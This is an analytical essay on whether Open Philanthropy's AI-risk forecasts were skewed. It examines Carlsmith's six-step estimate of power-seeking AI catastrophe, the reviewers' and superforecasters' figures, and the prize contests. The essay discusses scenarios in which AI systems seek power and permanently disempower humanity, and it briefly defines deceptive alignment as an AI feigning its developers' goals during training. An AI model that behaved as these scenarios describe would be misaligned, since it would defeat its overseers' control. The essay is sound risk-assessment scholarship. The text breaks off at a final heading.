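Whether the funder's risk estimates look too high or too low depends almost entirely on which outsiders they are compared with. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Carlsmith's 5% looks alarmist next to LeCun's figure and complacent next to Yampolskiy's. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI praised the report's reasoning but called the number "much too low". Superforecasters, however, were less worried about AI than the funder's staff were.

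Estimates by people closer to the funder don't settle the question either. In 2019 Shah guessed, very roughly, that there was a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who focus on the long-term future (his reasons are in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*). That is near the funder's published range, but he was then at a centre that it funded. AI researchers now quote odds of 10%, 20% or far more in public, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Open Philanthropy's 5% is lower than these, which suggests that it was not trying to cause alarm.

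The dates give less support to the charge of alarm, because the funder published a later date than the people closest to it expected. MacAskill recalled in the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff expected AI in ten to twenty years, and Ord's 2017 exercise at Oxford had produced an earlier middle date than Cotra's. A 2014 survey of AI experts, which another participant in the thread cited, had also found a median of 2040 for human-level AI, about ten years before Cotra's.

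Cotra's 2020 report was bold by the standards of other forecasters, however. It projected that somebody would spend $1 billion training a single AI model in 2025. In 2022, superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. A participant in the LessWrong thread concluded that the wider world had badly underestimated AI progress in the 2020s, which would make Cotra's report an improvement on mainstream opinion even though the date it forecast was late.

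The definitions also differ. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, pointed out that Cotra's "transformative AI" would have to speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20–30% a year. Someone could consistently expect human-level AI in 2040 and growth on that scale only in 2050. Barnett's own median for transformative AI in Cotra's sense is around 2045, and he doesn't think events have refuted her forecast.

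Yudkowsky has no published median to compare with Cotra's. One participant inferred a date of 2028 to 2030 from his bet with the economist Bryan Caplan and a later remark about whether newly conceived children would live to see kindergarten, though both were partly jokes. The participant guessed that Cotra would have expected AI of comparable power around 2056. He or she put the break-even point at about 2037, with a 55% chance that such AI would come before then, which left Yudkowsky only mildly ahead. Yudkowsky replied that his position had been that nobody knew, and that he said Cotra's date was too late only because people insisted on a direction.

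The comparison with private views favours the respectability charge, at least for risk. In May 2021, soon after Carlsmith's report, Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, asked people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. About 117 people received the survey and 44 answered. Their median answer was 30%. The four respondents from Open Philanthropy answered 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%, so three of them were far above Carlsmith's 5%.

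Those answers are not a clean test. Bensinger's question had no deadline, while Carlsmith's estimate ran only to 2070, and a future can be drastically worse than it might have been without being terrible. Four people is also a very small sample. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied and that knowing his views may have influenced their answers.

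The staff who judged the 2023 contest gave a second set of estimates, ranging from about 5% to about 50%, for the chance of an existential catastrophe if AI able to do nearly all valuable tasks arrived by 2070. Carlsmith's 5% had no such condition. If he had given that kind of AI an even chance of arriving by 2070, his figure would correspond to roughly 10% on the judges' terms, still near the bottom of their range. The judges came from both the global health and the longtermist sides of the organisation, yet none gave an estimate much below 5%. Thorstad could fairly point to that as a sign of a shared outlook, since none of them held LeCun's view. But a tenfold spread is more disagreement than one would expect from a group that had persuaded itself of a single answer.

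Staff published their higher estimates, which counts against the respectability charge. Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* includes a 2022 piece in which Cotra argued that AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead with the most straightforward approach to building transformative AI. In August 2022, before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover below 10% or above 90%. The reports Yudkowsky objects to were also by individual staff members, which weakens any reply that these pieces lacked the organisation's official backing.

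Muehlhauser gives a different reason for the gap. Since 2010, his own reasoning has led him to the conclusion that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, it will probably kill or disempower everyone. His overall view is more agnostic because he also gives weight to historical comparisons and many other people's opinions. He believes he differs from Yudkowsky mainly over how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology, and only a little because of social pressure. If that is typical, a researcher can publish a lower number than his private reasoning suggests without hiding anything. An outsider would still have trouble telling this modesty from deference to respectable opinion, since both pull an estimate towards what other people think.

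### Karnofsky's revision and others

Several forecasts have become more urgent. Carlsmith raised his estimate of the risk to more than 10% about a year after his report. In 2022 Cotra revised her forecast to about 2040, which Bensinger noted was within a few years of the last figure he had heard from somebody at MIRI. By December 2025 Karnofsky's estimate had risen above his own earlier range for 2036.

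Carlsmith and Cotra both made their changes in 2022, and ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November that year, so they had apparently begun to revise before short timelines became a mainstream opinion. The respectability charge therefore fits their changes less well than it first appears to. Karnofsky's change came later and fits almost any account, because AI progressed faster than most people had expected and an independent forecaster with his starting point would probably have revised in the same direction.

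Karnofsky now expects AI sooner than he did, but he is less open to the most pessimistic estimates of its danger. He says that if he gave a range today for the risk of takeover, its upper end would be about 50%, not 90%. A desire to seem moderate might explain the second change, but it doesn't explain the first very well, and a general bias towards alarm has the opposite problem.

### Why the charges do not cancel out

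A funder can be criticised from both sides and still be substantially wrong, because the two biases can differ in size. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence would put the risk at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If recruiting worried people doubled the odds and a concern for respectability then divided them by four, the published figure would be about 11%. That is only a little over half of what it should be, yet it would attract criticism from both directions.

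The two pressures could also affect different decisions. Recruitment influences which views a funder's staff hold, while worries about reputation influence which of those views it publishes or acts on. Correcting for one pressure may therefore worsen the effect of the other. In the example above, a funder that responded to Thorstad by hiring sceptics would move its published estimate further from 20%. If recruitment had the stronger effect, a funder that responded to Yudkowsky by encouraging its staff to be blunter would increase the exaggeration.

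Both groups of critics could be partly right about the money. Open Philanthropy might have given too much to AI compared with global health, as Thorstad's lower estimates would suggest, and still have been too timid in choosing among AI projects. Those would be two separate mistakes, and neither would offset the other.

Either charge can also become impossible to test. If Carlsmith had published 40%, a critic who suspects the funder of exaggerating risk could have called it scaremongering. He published 5%, and the same critic can say that even a 5% chance of extinction is enough to justify a very large programme. If the critic would treat any estimate as confirming the charge, the published one is not evidence for or against bias.

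In the LessWrong thread, Yudkowsky suggested that the superforecasters had given a low forecast because their funder wanted one. A participant objected that the funder's staff expected much faster progress than the superforecasters did, so pressure to agree should have pushed the forecasts towards faster progress. Yudkowsky proposed that the funder had let them know it wanted disagreement, but only in the direction of longer timelines and lower risk. The participant replied that one could just as easily argue that the funder would want outsiders more extreme than itself, to make its own views look moderate. Yudkowsky then moved somewhat towards the simpler explanation that the superforecasters had honestly got it wrong.

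He deserves credit for saying in advance what would persuade him about the funding, which few critics on either side have done. A sharper test would need records of what people believed at the time. One participant wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they could not yet reveal. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It reveals nothing about the contents, but anyone can use it later to check that the text has not changed. If Open Philanthropy's staff had done this in 2020, readers could now compare their private estimates with the published ones, instead of relying on what people remembered in 2025.

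## How questions and reviewers were chosen for the reports

A researcher can change a forecast before weighing any evidence by choosing exactly what to forecast, by what date, and in how many steps. Carlsmith (2021) explained these choices as he made them in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and Open Philanthropy later published other people's answers to the same questions. His report therefore shows better than the others how much the choices matter.

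### The target and the deadline

Carlsmith forecast one kind of AI catastrophe, in which deployed AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower nearly everyone. He left out disasters in which people use obedient AI systems to do harm. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, put the risk of Carlsmith's kind at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%. A funder deciding how much AI matters needs the broader estimate, and a reader who mistakes Carlsmith's estimate for the total risk will think the danger is smaller than Carlsmith does.

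Carlsmith also set aside how to lower the risk and how that work would compare with work on other problems. A budget depends on these questions at least as much as on the risk itself, since a 5% chance of catastrophe doesn't justify a grant that leaves the chance at 5%. So although a low estimate could have undermined the AI programme, a high one could not show that the programme was worth its cost.

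The forecasts also depend on how the dangerous technology is defined. Carlsmith asked about "APS" systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The superforecasters whom Open Philanthropy later paid to review his report gave an 80% chance that building such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would exist by then. Carlsmith noted that the two answers are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he wasn't sure the difference was large enough to explain the gap. If he had built his argument on AGI, his starting figure might have been much lower,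 though some of his later figures might have been higher, since a more capable system is presumably more dangerous.

He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether he was right, and he noted that a later date would raise the estimate. The superforecasters' answers give some idea of how much. They put the risk by 2070 at 1%, but gave a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070. Multiplied by their 40% chance of AGI by 2070, that comes to 2.4%, more than double the first figure, although the two questions also differ in wording.

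### Six steps to 5%

Carlsmith split his question into six claims about the world by 2070. He gave each one a probability on the assumption that all the claims before it were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
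4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The first two claims together have a probability of 52%. Adding the third reduces it to about 21%, the fourth to 13.5%, the fifth to 5.4% and the sixth to about 5.1%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six claims.

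Small changes in the inputs change the result a lot. If Carlsmith had raised each of the first five figures by ten percentage points, he would have got 12%. His own low and high guesses for the six claims gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Anyone at the funder who wanted a particular answer could have reached it using only reasonable assumptions, and so could the report's critics. A single overall estimate with no steps would have hidden this sensitivity.

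### Whether the steps pull the estimate down

Nate Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5% estimate reflected the number of steps in the argument more than the risk from AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that people who want to appear reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%. An argument with *n* steps then gets a total probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's six-step estimate lies between those two figures, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%.

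Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities would be a mistake only if the steps have causes in common. Suppose a disaster requires three steps to go wrong, and all three depend on whether governments and companies are competent, which is equally likely to be true or false. Each step has a 10% chance of going wrong if they are competent and a 90% chance if they are not. Each step therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the true probability of all three going wrong is 36.5%, because disaster is 73% likely if governments and companies are incompetent. A forecaster who took the steps in order would have to give 50% for the first, 82% for the second if the first went wrong, and 89% for the third if the first two did. Soares and Lifland both thought that people are reluctant to give figures that high because such figures feel overconfident.

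Carlsmith had expected some of this criticism. In an appendix, he cut the argument to three claims and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, since he had tried to make his figures consistent across the versions and doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias. He also restated the argument as a list of ways humanity might avoid disaster, and got a 95% chance of survival. Soares replied that this version had the same fault, because any one of the listed ways was enough. He suggested listing what humanity *needs* to survive, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone who gave those conditions 50%, 75% and 60% would get a 22.5% chance of survival.

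Carlsmith found that useful but didn't accept that humanity needs all three conditions, since it might survive with less than 20 years' warning, for example. He thought that some arguments do depend on many separate things happening, and that an honest forecaster has to work out how many. He considered three to be close to the minimum for this one, since powerful AI has to arrive, controlling it has to be hard, and people have to fail. He also doubted that the difficulty of the technical problem was closely related to how soon AI arrives or how well society responds. But he conceded part of the point, telling Soares that he had been thinking of changing his figure for the fifth claim, because a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage is more likely to be one in which it takes over completely.

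Lifland objected that Carlsmith's steps encourage a reader to think about whether a particular system would go wrong, when a safe world requires every company and government capable of building one to avoid the mistake. He compared the problem to a board game, in which good players look for positions that almost guarantee a win. The goal here would be a world in which nobody is likely to deploy an AI system that takes over. Carlsmith answered that forecasting a good future would bring in too many other questions, including human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. But he agreed that he could have put more emphasis on the need for a state in which no one deploys such a system.

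The number of steps seems to matter, but less than Soares feared. When he filled in Carlsmith's six steps himself, he got about 69%, compared with 77% from the three-step version. That difference is small beside the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%, most of which came from disagreement about AI and about how well society would cope. The six-step format probably lowered Carlsmith's estimate, so it is a poor explanation for any exaggeration. It fits the charge of respectability better, though the format could have lowered his estimate without his wanting to appear moderate.

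### The invited reviewers

Carlsmith acknowledged that he and the people he talked to most about AI risk, his friends and colleagues, were "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about it. He thanked 22 people for input at earlier stages of the project. At least five of them, including Karnofsky, worked at Open Philanthropy, so colleagues with a direct interest in the answer had an early chance to influence the report. The list also included Yudkowsky, Soares and several researchers from other organisations.

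Open Philanthropy then looked for outside reviewers. In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith wrote that it had solicited reviews "from various sources", but gave no rule for choosing them, no fees and no declarations of interest. Twelve reviews are public, two of them anonymous. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote one but declined to publish it in that format. Lifland's review joined the list in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. The public spreadsheet gives each reviewer's overall estimate of the risk by 2070:

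| Reviewer | Overall risk | Main reasons for differing from Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Over 77% | Expects AI sooner and a poor response from society |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Expects AI around 2030 and doubts that early warnings would be enough |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | Thinks the framing understates the danger of having many developers |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Wants more on the balance of power between safe and unsafe AI systems |
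| Neel Nanda | 9% | Thinks the report treats decision-makers as too rational |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | Somewhat more hopeful that people would avoid the worst failures |
| David Wallace | 2% | Expects AI later, and thinks building it may require understanding its goals |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Expects society to learn from early failures |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Expects AI later, and failures that are fairly easy to correct |
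| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Expects AI later, and thinks it may be easy to train systems not to seek power |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Under 0.001% | Expects human misuse of AI to prompt early corrections |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | Doubts that AI systems would seek power or could disempower people permanently |

The funder evidently included reviewers who disagreed with it. Seven of the twelve put the risk below Carlsmith's 5% and five put it above. The lowest figure, Thorstad's, is one in five million.

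With estimates this far apart, the choice of reviewers largely determines what the group appears to think. The median is a little under 3%, but three high estimates pull the mean up to about 17%. Without the three most worried reviewers the median would be 2%, and without the three least worried it would be 9%. The funder could have produced any of these results by changing a few invitations. It limited the harm a skewed list could do by publishing every estimate and not presenting an average as the verdict of outside experts. That protection doesn't always exist. In a 2023 study of disagreement about AI that Open Philanthropy funded, its staff referred some of the experts in the "concerned" group, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

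At least three reviewers had ties to the funder or the report: Thorstad through his consulting work, Soares through a grant to his employer, and Garfinkel through reading earlier drafts and discussing them with Carlsmith. Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, Soares the highest and Garfinkel one of the lowest, so the ties did not produce agreement with Carlsmith. They might still have affected what a reviewer chose to criticise, or how sharply, which readers can't judge from a table of probabilities.

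The reviewers also worked within Carlsmith's framing. The form they filled in, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, first asked whether the report's main project made sense, but then asked for probabilities on his claims. They sent their answers to a staff member named Nick, presumably Nick Beckstead, whom Carlsmith thanks for guiding the investigation. Nick shared the answers with Carlsmith by default, although reviewers could send private comments separately. Carlsmith then published his replies alongside many of the comments.

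Garfinkel called the report much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, and fair to both sides. But he had trouble picturing what "permanent disempowerment" would look like, so he found it hard to give a probability for the report's central claim. He still entered 30% for that step on the form, and a reader of the spreadsheet would not know how unsure he was about what the 30% referred to. Soares didn't keep to the six steps and gave one figure for several of them together.

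In September 2020, Cotra posted a draft of her report on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, so critics could volunteer instead of being chosen by the funder. But the forum attracts few people who think AI safety is unimportant. Much of the checking of Davidson's takeoff model happened before outsiders could see it. Of the three review processes, Carlsmith's left the clearest record of who disagreed and by how much.

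### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later paid for a check by people who did not work on AI risk for a living. It recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment Inc., a company that organises superforecasters and that Open Philanthropy had already hired in 2020. The idea came from the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed.

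Twenty-one superforecasters filled in nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers. The spreadsheet lists ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, and names none of them. They first worked alone, in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters could add estimates. After a last round in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's most recent forecast.

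| Claim | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
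| Overall risk by 2070 | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher odds than Carlsmith to the first half of the argument, which is that companies would be able to build dangerous systems, would want to, and would find it hard to make them safe. They were less worried than he was about what would happen next, because they expected people to contain the damage long before humanity lost control. A single overall question would have shown a fivefold difference but not its source, so in this case splitting the question into six steps helped readers.

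The steps also give some further evidence on Soares's objection. The six medians from 2023 multiply to about 0.2%, while the superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%. This looks like the effect he described. But the 2022 medians multiply to about 0.9%, well above that round's overall median of 0.3%. Part of the discrepancy arises because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. Most individual superforecasters gave an overall figure close to the product of their own six answers. One exception gave 15%, though the product of that person's six answers was only 0.4%.

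The final claim, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, caused a different problem. Carlsmith gave it 95% and the superforecasters gave it 40%, but the answer depends partly on what one values and on whether a future run by AI systems might be good. Carlsmith called it substantially a question of philosophy rather than forecasting. A record of accurate predictions about elections or wars doesn't give anyone much authority on it, yet the superforecasters' estimate was multiplied with the others. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of the 2023 medians from about 0.2% to 0.5%, still far below his overall estimate.

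Four of the twenty-one forecasters, all in the AI expert group, declined to make their written reviews public. Carlsmith also changed a few entries in the public spreadsheet after discussing them with Good Judgment. He averaged two sets of answers from a forecaster who had used two definitions of strategic awareness, and he replaced another's figures where he thought the written review called for different ones. He disclosed both changes, and they look sensible, but it would have been better for someone else to make them because the forecasters were reviewing his own report.

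### What Carlsmith did with the answer

By the time Carlsmith published the results, his own estimate of the risk had risen above 10%, at least ten times the superforecasters' estimate. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023), he wrote that he had moved somewhat towards their view, but not heavily. The written arguments he had read in the reviews hadn't changed his mind much. He was unsure how far to defer to bare numbers on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does.

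These are respectable reasons. An analyst who gave up a view every time a panel disagreed would add nothing to the panel, and his doubts about long-range questions are fair because none of these forecasts will resolve for decades. But he granted that much of the disagreement was about how to weigh the considerations, which might be where good forecasters have the greatest advantage. If so, the quality of their written arguments is a poor guide to how much to trust their forecasts.

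The exercise is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for an unwelcome answer and let people see it. An organisation trying only to protect its AI programme could have let the project end when FTX collapsed. But Carlsmith both wrote the questions and publicly explained why the answers should change little. Open Philanthropy's page on the contract listed no result that would have led it to reconsider its spending. The stakes were considerable, since a fivefold drop in the estimated risk more than halved the AI budget in the earlier example of a funder that ranks causes directly. David Mathers, a commenter on Carlsmith's post, thought the results deserved far more attention because they were a mostly outside check on what many effective altruist organisations consider the best use of their money.

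Carlsmith acknowledged that if higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried. How far he should have moved depends on how surprised he was. Suppose he started at 10% and would have gone up to 16% if their estimates had been higher than his. If he had thought there was a 75% chance that their estimates would be lower, then seeing lower ones should have moved him only to 8%. If he had thought the chance was 50%, he should have moved to 4%. Carlsmith believed he would have expected lower estimates, but he had not written down a forecast beforehand, so nobody can check whether he moved far enough.

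## Prize contests and other invited challenges

When a funder offers a prize for changing its mind, it has to publish its beliefs first, which makes any later change in those beliefs easier to check. The FTX Future Fund announced such a prize in September 2022. Open Philanthropy announced one in March 2023, with much less prize money and no outside judges.

### The Future Fund's prize

AI was among the Future Fund's top priorities, and the fund thought better answers about AI could change how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Nick Beckstead, whom Carlsmith had thanked for guiding his report, announced the prize. He wrote that the fund's interest in AI rested on difficult judgements that outsiders had not examined enough, and that the whole concern might prove to be "a misguided sideshow". He published three estimates, which he described as his own betting odds, and put a price on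 moving each of them:

| Claim | Estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential through loss of control of AGI, if AGI exists by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of these questions and $200,000 for a standard critique of its position. Even if nobody won a large prize, it promised $50,000 prizes for the three most useful analyses and $15,000 for at least three more.

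Beckstead accepted that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit that the spending was a mistake. He therefore arranged for Good Judgment to choose a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused someone one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000, for up to one entrant on each of the three claims. The panel could also award additional smaller prizes. This was a stronger outside check than anything in Open Philanthropy's contest, but it applied only to the prizes, and the panel could not make the fund act on an argument.

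The judges would also have seen only entries that forum readers had voted up or somebody had nominated, and the fund did not plan to read the rest. Several commenters objected that the people who vote on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong mostly share the fund's outlook, so an unfamiliar argument from a stranger might never reach a judge. One said that in an earlier Open Philanthropy contest on new causes, half the winning essays had attracted almost no attention on the forum and won only because the funder had promised to read every entry.

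Another commenter asked why anyone should expect to persuade the fund when earlier critics had not. They went through the eight published reviews of two of Davidson's 2021 reports, on which Beckstead relied, and judged five strongly negative. The economist Dietrich Vollrath, for example, put the chance of explosive growth at about zero. A reply, apparently from Davidson, said that some of these reviewers had objected to the precision of his figures rather than their size, and that the reviews were more favorable overall than the quotations suggested. Still, an entrant could not tell from the announcement which objections had failed to persuade the fund, or why.

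Commenters also disputed the payment rule. Two entrants who each move the fund halfway to the threshold get nothing, and an entrant with evidence on both sides has a reason to leave out one side. One commenter proposed paying in proportion to the size of the shift. Another replied that this would overpay for small shifts, because a shift a tenth as large changes about a tenth as many decisions and improves each by about a tenth as much, so it is worth about a hundredth as much.

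The fund's contest also left out the argument that the risk was high but grants could do little to lower it. That argument could have mattered more than any of these details, but it would not have changed any of the three estimates. Open Philanthropy's contest left it out too.

The fund never found out whether its design worked, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead added a note to his announcement saying it was now very unlikely that anyone would be paid.

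### Open Philanthropy's contest

Later that month, Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, said that Open Philanthropy would run a contest of its own. One aim was to get people who had started work for the Future Fund's prize to publish it. Schukraft and Favaloro launched it on 10 March 2023 with two questions:

- What is the probability that AGI is developed by 1 January 2043?
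- If AGI is developed by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

Open Philanthropy offered $225,000, divided into two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. A panel of its own staff judged the entries. Open Philanthropy kept the judges anonymous so that nobody could tailor an entry to one judge's beliefs, but it published the range of their probabilities, which was about 10% to 45% on the first question and about 5% to 50% on the second. It told entrants that its published work on AI, including the writing of Cotra, Karnofsky, Carlsmith and Davidson, broadly represented the panel's views.

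The judges gave 67% weight to how far an essay raised considerations that changed their beliefs, and 33% to how well it clarified the concepts involved. They did not require a shift of any particular size, so an essay could win by changing their beliefs only slightly if the others changed them less. A screening panel checked every entry blind for good faith and sent all those that passed to the judges. An unknown writer therefore had a better chance of being read than under the Future Fund's rules.

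The judges' anonymity was a disadvantage for everyone except the entrants, because readers could not tell whether a judge had written one of the reports under challenge or managed AI grants.

### Whether outsiders should judge

Two days after the launch, Thorstad asked whether Open Philanthropy would consider a broader panel of judges. He said the contest would be more credible if the judges' views were closer to those of the field as a whole. Schukraft replied that the funder had considered outside judges and decided against them because the contest was meant to change Open Philanthropy's own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view. He admitted that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different outlook because they did not know the conventions of that person's field.

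Most commenters who joined in sided with Schukraft. One, who posts as Larks, argued for variety among the staff and entrants rather than on the panel. Larks reasoned that if Open Philanthropy put a social conservative on the panel and an essay won by appealing to her, the funder would have paid for an argument it did not find persuasive. Nathan Young likewise wanted the money to go to whatever changed the funder's mind.

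Thorstad replied that arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling are not necessarily compelling. He thought a foundation running a scientific prize would normally put one or two of its own people on the panel, fill the other places with established experts, allow at least six months for original research and hide the entrants' names from the judges. Open Philanthropy had allowed under twelve weeks, although it accepted work published since the previous September.

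David Mathers, who put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI by 2100 at about one in a thousand, went further and suggested that a funder could commit to acting on the judgement of a suitably diverse group instead of its own. If that group is more likely to be right, he argued, Schukraft's wish to update the funder's opinion is misplaced, because that opinion should not be setting the policy.

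Each side was right about a different purpose of the contest. Schukraft's panel suited a contest meant to inform the staff, because only they can report what changed their minds. It could not show outsiders that the funder's views had survived a fair test. Chris Leong suggested a second contest for that purpose, but the Future Fund had already shown how one contest could serve both. Open Philanthropy could have kept its own judges and also asked an outside panel which essays the panel would have rewarded. A large difference between the two lists would have been useful to outsiders as well as the staff.

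### The winners

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for arguing that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within thirty years. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so interest rates ought to be high if investors believed that either was coming.
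- Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that leaves its good behaviour behind.
- David Wheaton won a second prize for putting the default chance of deceptive alignment below 1%. A deceptively aligned AI would pretend to share its developers' goals during training in order to pursue others later.
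- Zach Freitas-Groff won a second prize for estimating the risk of an AI takeover from the record of comparable cases.
- Michael Cohen won a third prize for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe in the sense that matters here.
- Alex Bates won a third prize for arguing that uncertainty about each step towards a catastrophe makes a low risk more likely than the usual estimates imply.

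Several readers found the judges' choices weak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the essay on markets and stood by his criticism. Daniel Eth thought it was obvious that markets were not expecting AGI, so he couldn't see what the judges had learned. Matthew Barnett valued the attempt to test the claim precisely, but pointed out that people could save more if they hoped for longer lives or great investment returns, which would push interest rates down.

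The dispute over Bates's essay was about how to average forecasters' estimates. Bates used the geometric mean of their odds, which gives low estimates more influence than an ordinary average does. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is about 25% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the ordinary average was right and said it would make Bates's headline figure 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean and instead blamed the assumption that the stages are independent, the fault Soares had warned about in arguments with many steps.

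Stein-Perlman also worried that people would treat the winning essays as good because Open Philanthropy had chosen them. The judges had tried to prevent this by saying that they didn't endorse every argument and that another panel might reasonably have picked other winners. But a funder with this much standing in a small field can't fully control how people interpret its prize decisions.

### Why the winners all leaned one way

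All six essays gave reasons to expect AI later or to fear it less. The most generous explanation is that Open Philanthropy was open to dissent. It paid people to criticise the case for one of its largest programmes and sent readers to their essays, which a funder bent on raising alarm would have had little reason to do. But the $225,000 in prizes was about half of one per cent of the $46 million it gave to technical AI safety research the following year, so paying critics required a much smaller change in its spending than following their advice would have.

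Schukraft's simpler explanation was that the staff wanted the best challenges to their views, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the staff were. This explains why the winners disagreed with the judges, but not why they all disagreed in the same direction. No judge put the risk much above 50%, so an essay arguing for 90% would also have challenged their views.

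Some of the imbalance arises because Beckstead's two thresholds were not equally far from his estimate. His risk estimate of 15% was 8 points above the lower threshold and 20 points below the upper one. If he expected good arguments to move him to one or the other, then to be consistent he had to think the lower one 2.5 times as likely. If the same ratio applied independently to each of Open Philanthropy's six winners, the chance that all six would argue for the lower side was about 13%, compared with less than 2% if both directions had been equally likely.

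Yudkowsky gave a harsher explanation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He called the winning essays "two Stalins" critiques, after the critic who tells a dictatorship that its only fault is having one Stalin when it needs two. He meant that the funder welcomed criticism only from the respectable side, which advised it to worry even less. He thought the result was obvious in advance, and noted that the funder's staff later moved in the opposite direction.

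Some evidence fits his account. An essay by Marius Hobbhahn, which corrected Cotra's method and got earlier dates, won nothing, though a commenter on the winners' announcement said it deserved more discussion. Another commenter asked Open Philanthropy to state its current view of the risk at the top of the announcement, saying that it seemed to be backing away from the problem just as the problem became urgent.

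But Yudkowsky made his claim in December 2025, more than two years after the result, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction. The criticism was also less comfortable for the staff than he suggests, since a lower estimate of the risk would threaten the AI programme's budget more than any other finding.

The best evidence would be how many of the 135 entries argued for each side. Six winners arguing for later AI or lower risk would be unremarkable if 120 entries had argued that way, but Yudkowsky would have a strong case if half had argued for more urgency. Schukraft had expected most entrants to share the staff's basic outlook, which makes a heavily sceptical pool less likely, but he didn't report the split. On current evidence, his explanation and the arithmetic above account for most of the result, and Yudkowsky's explanation may account for the rest.

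### How far the judges moved

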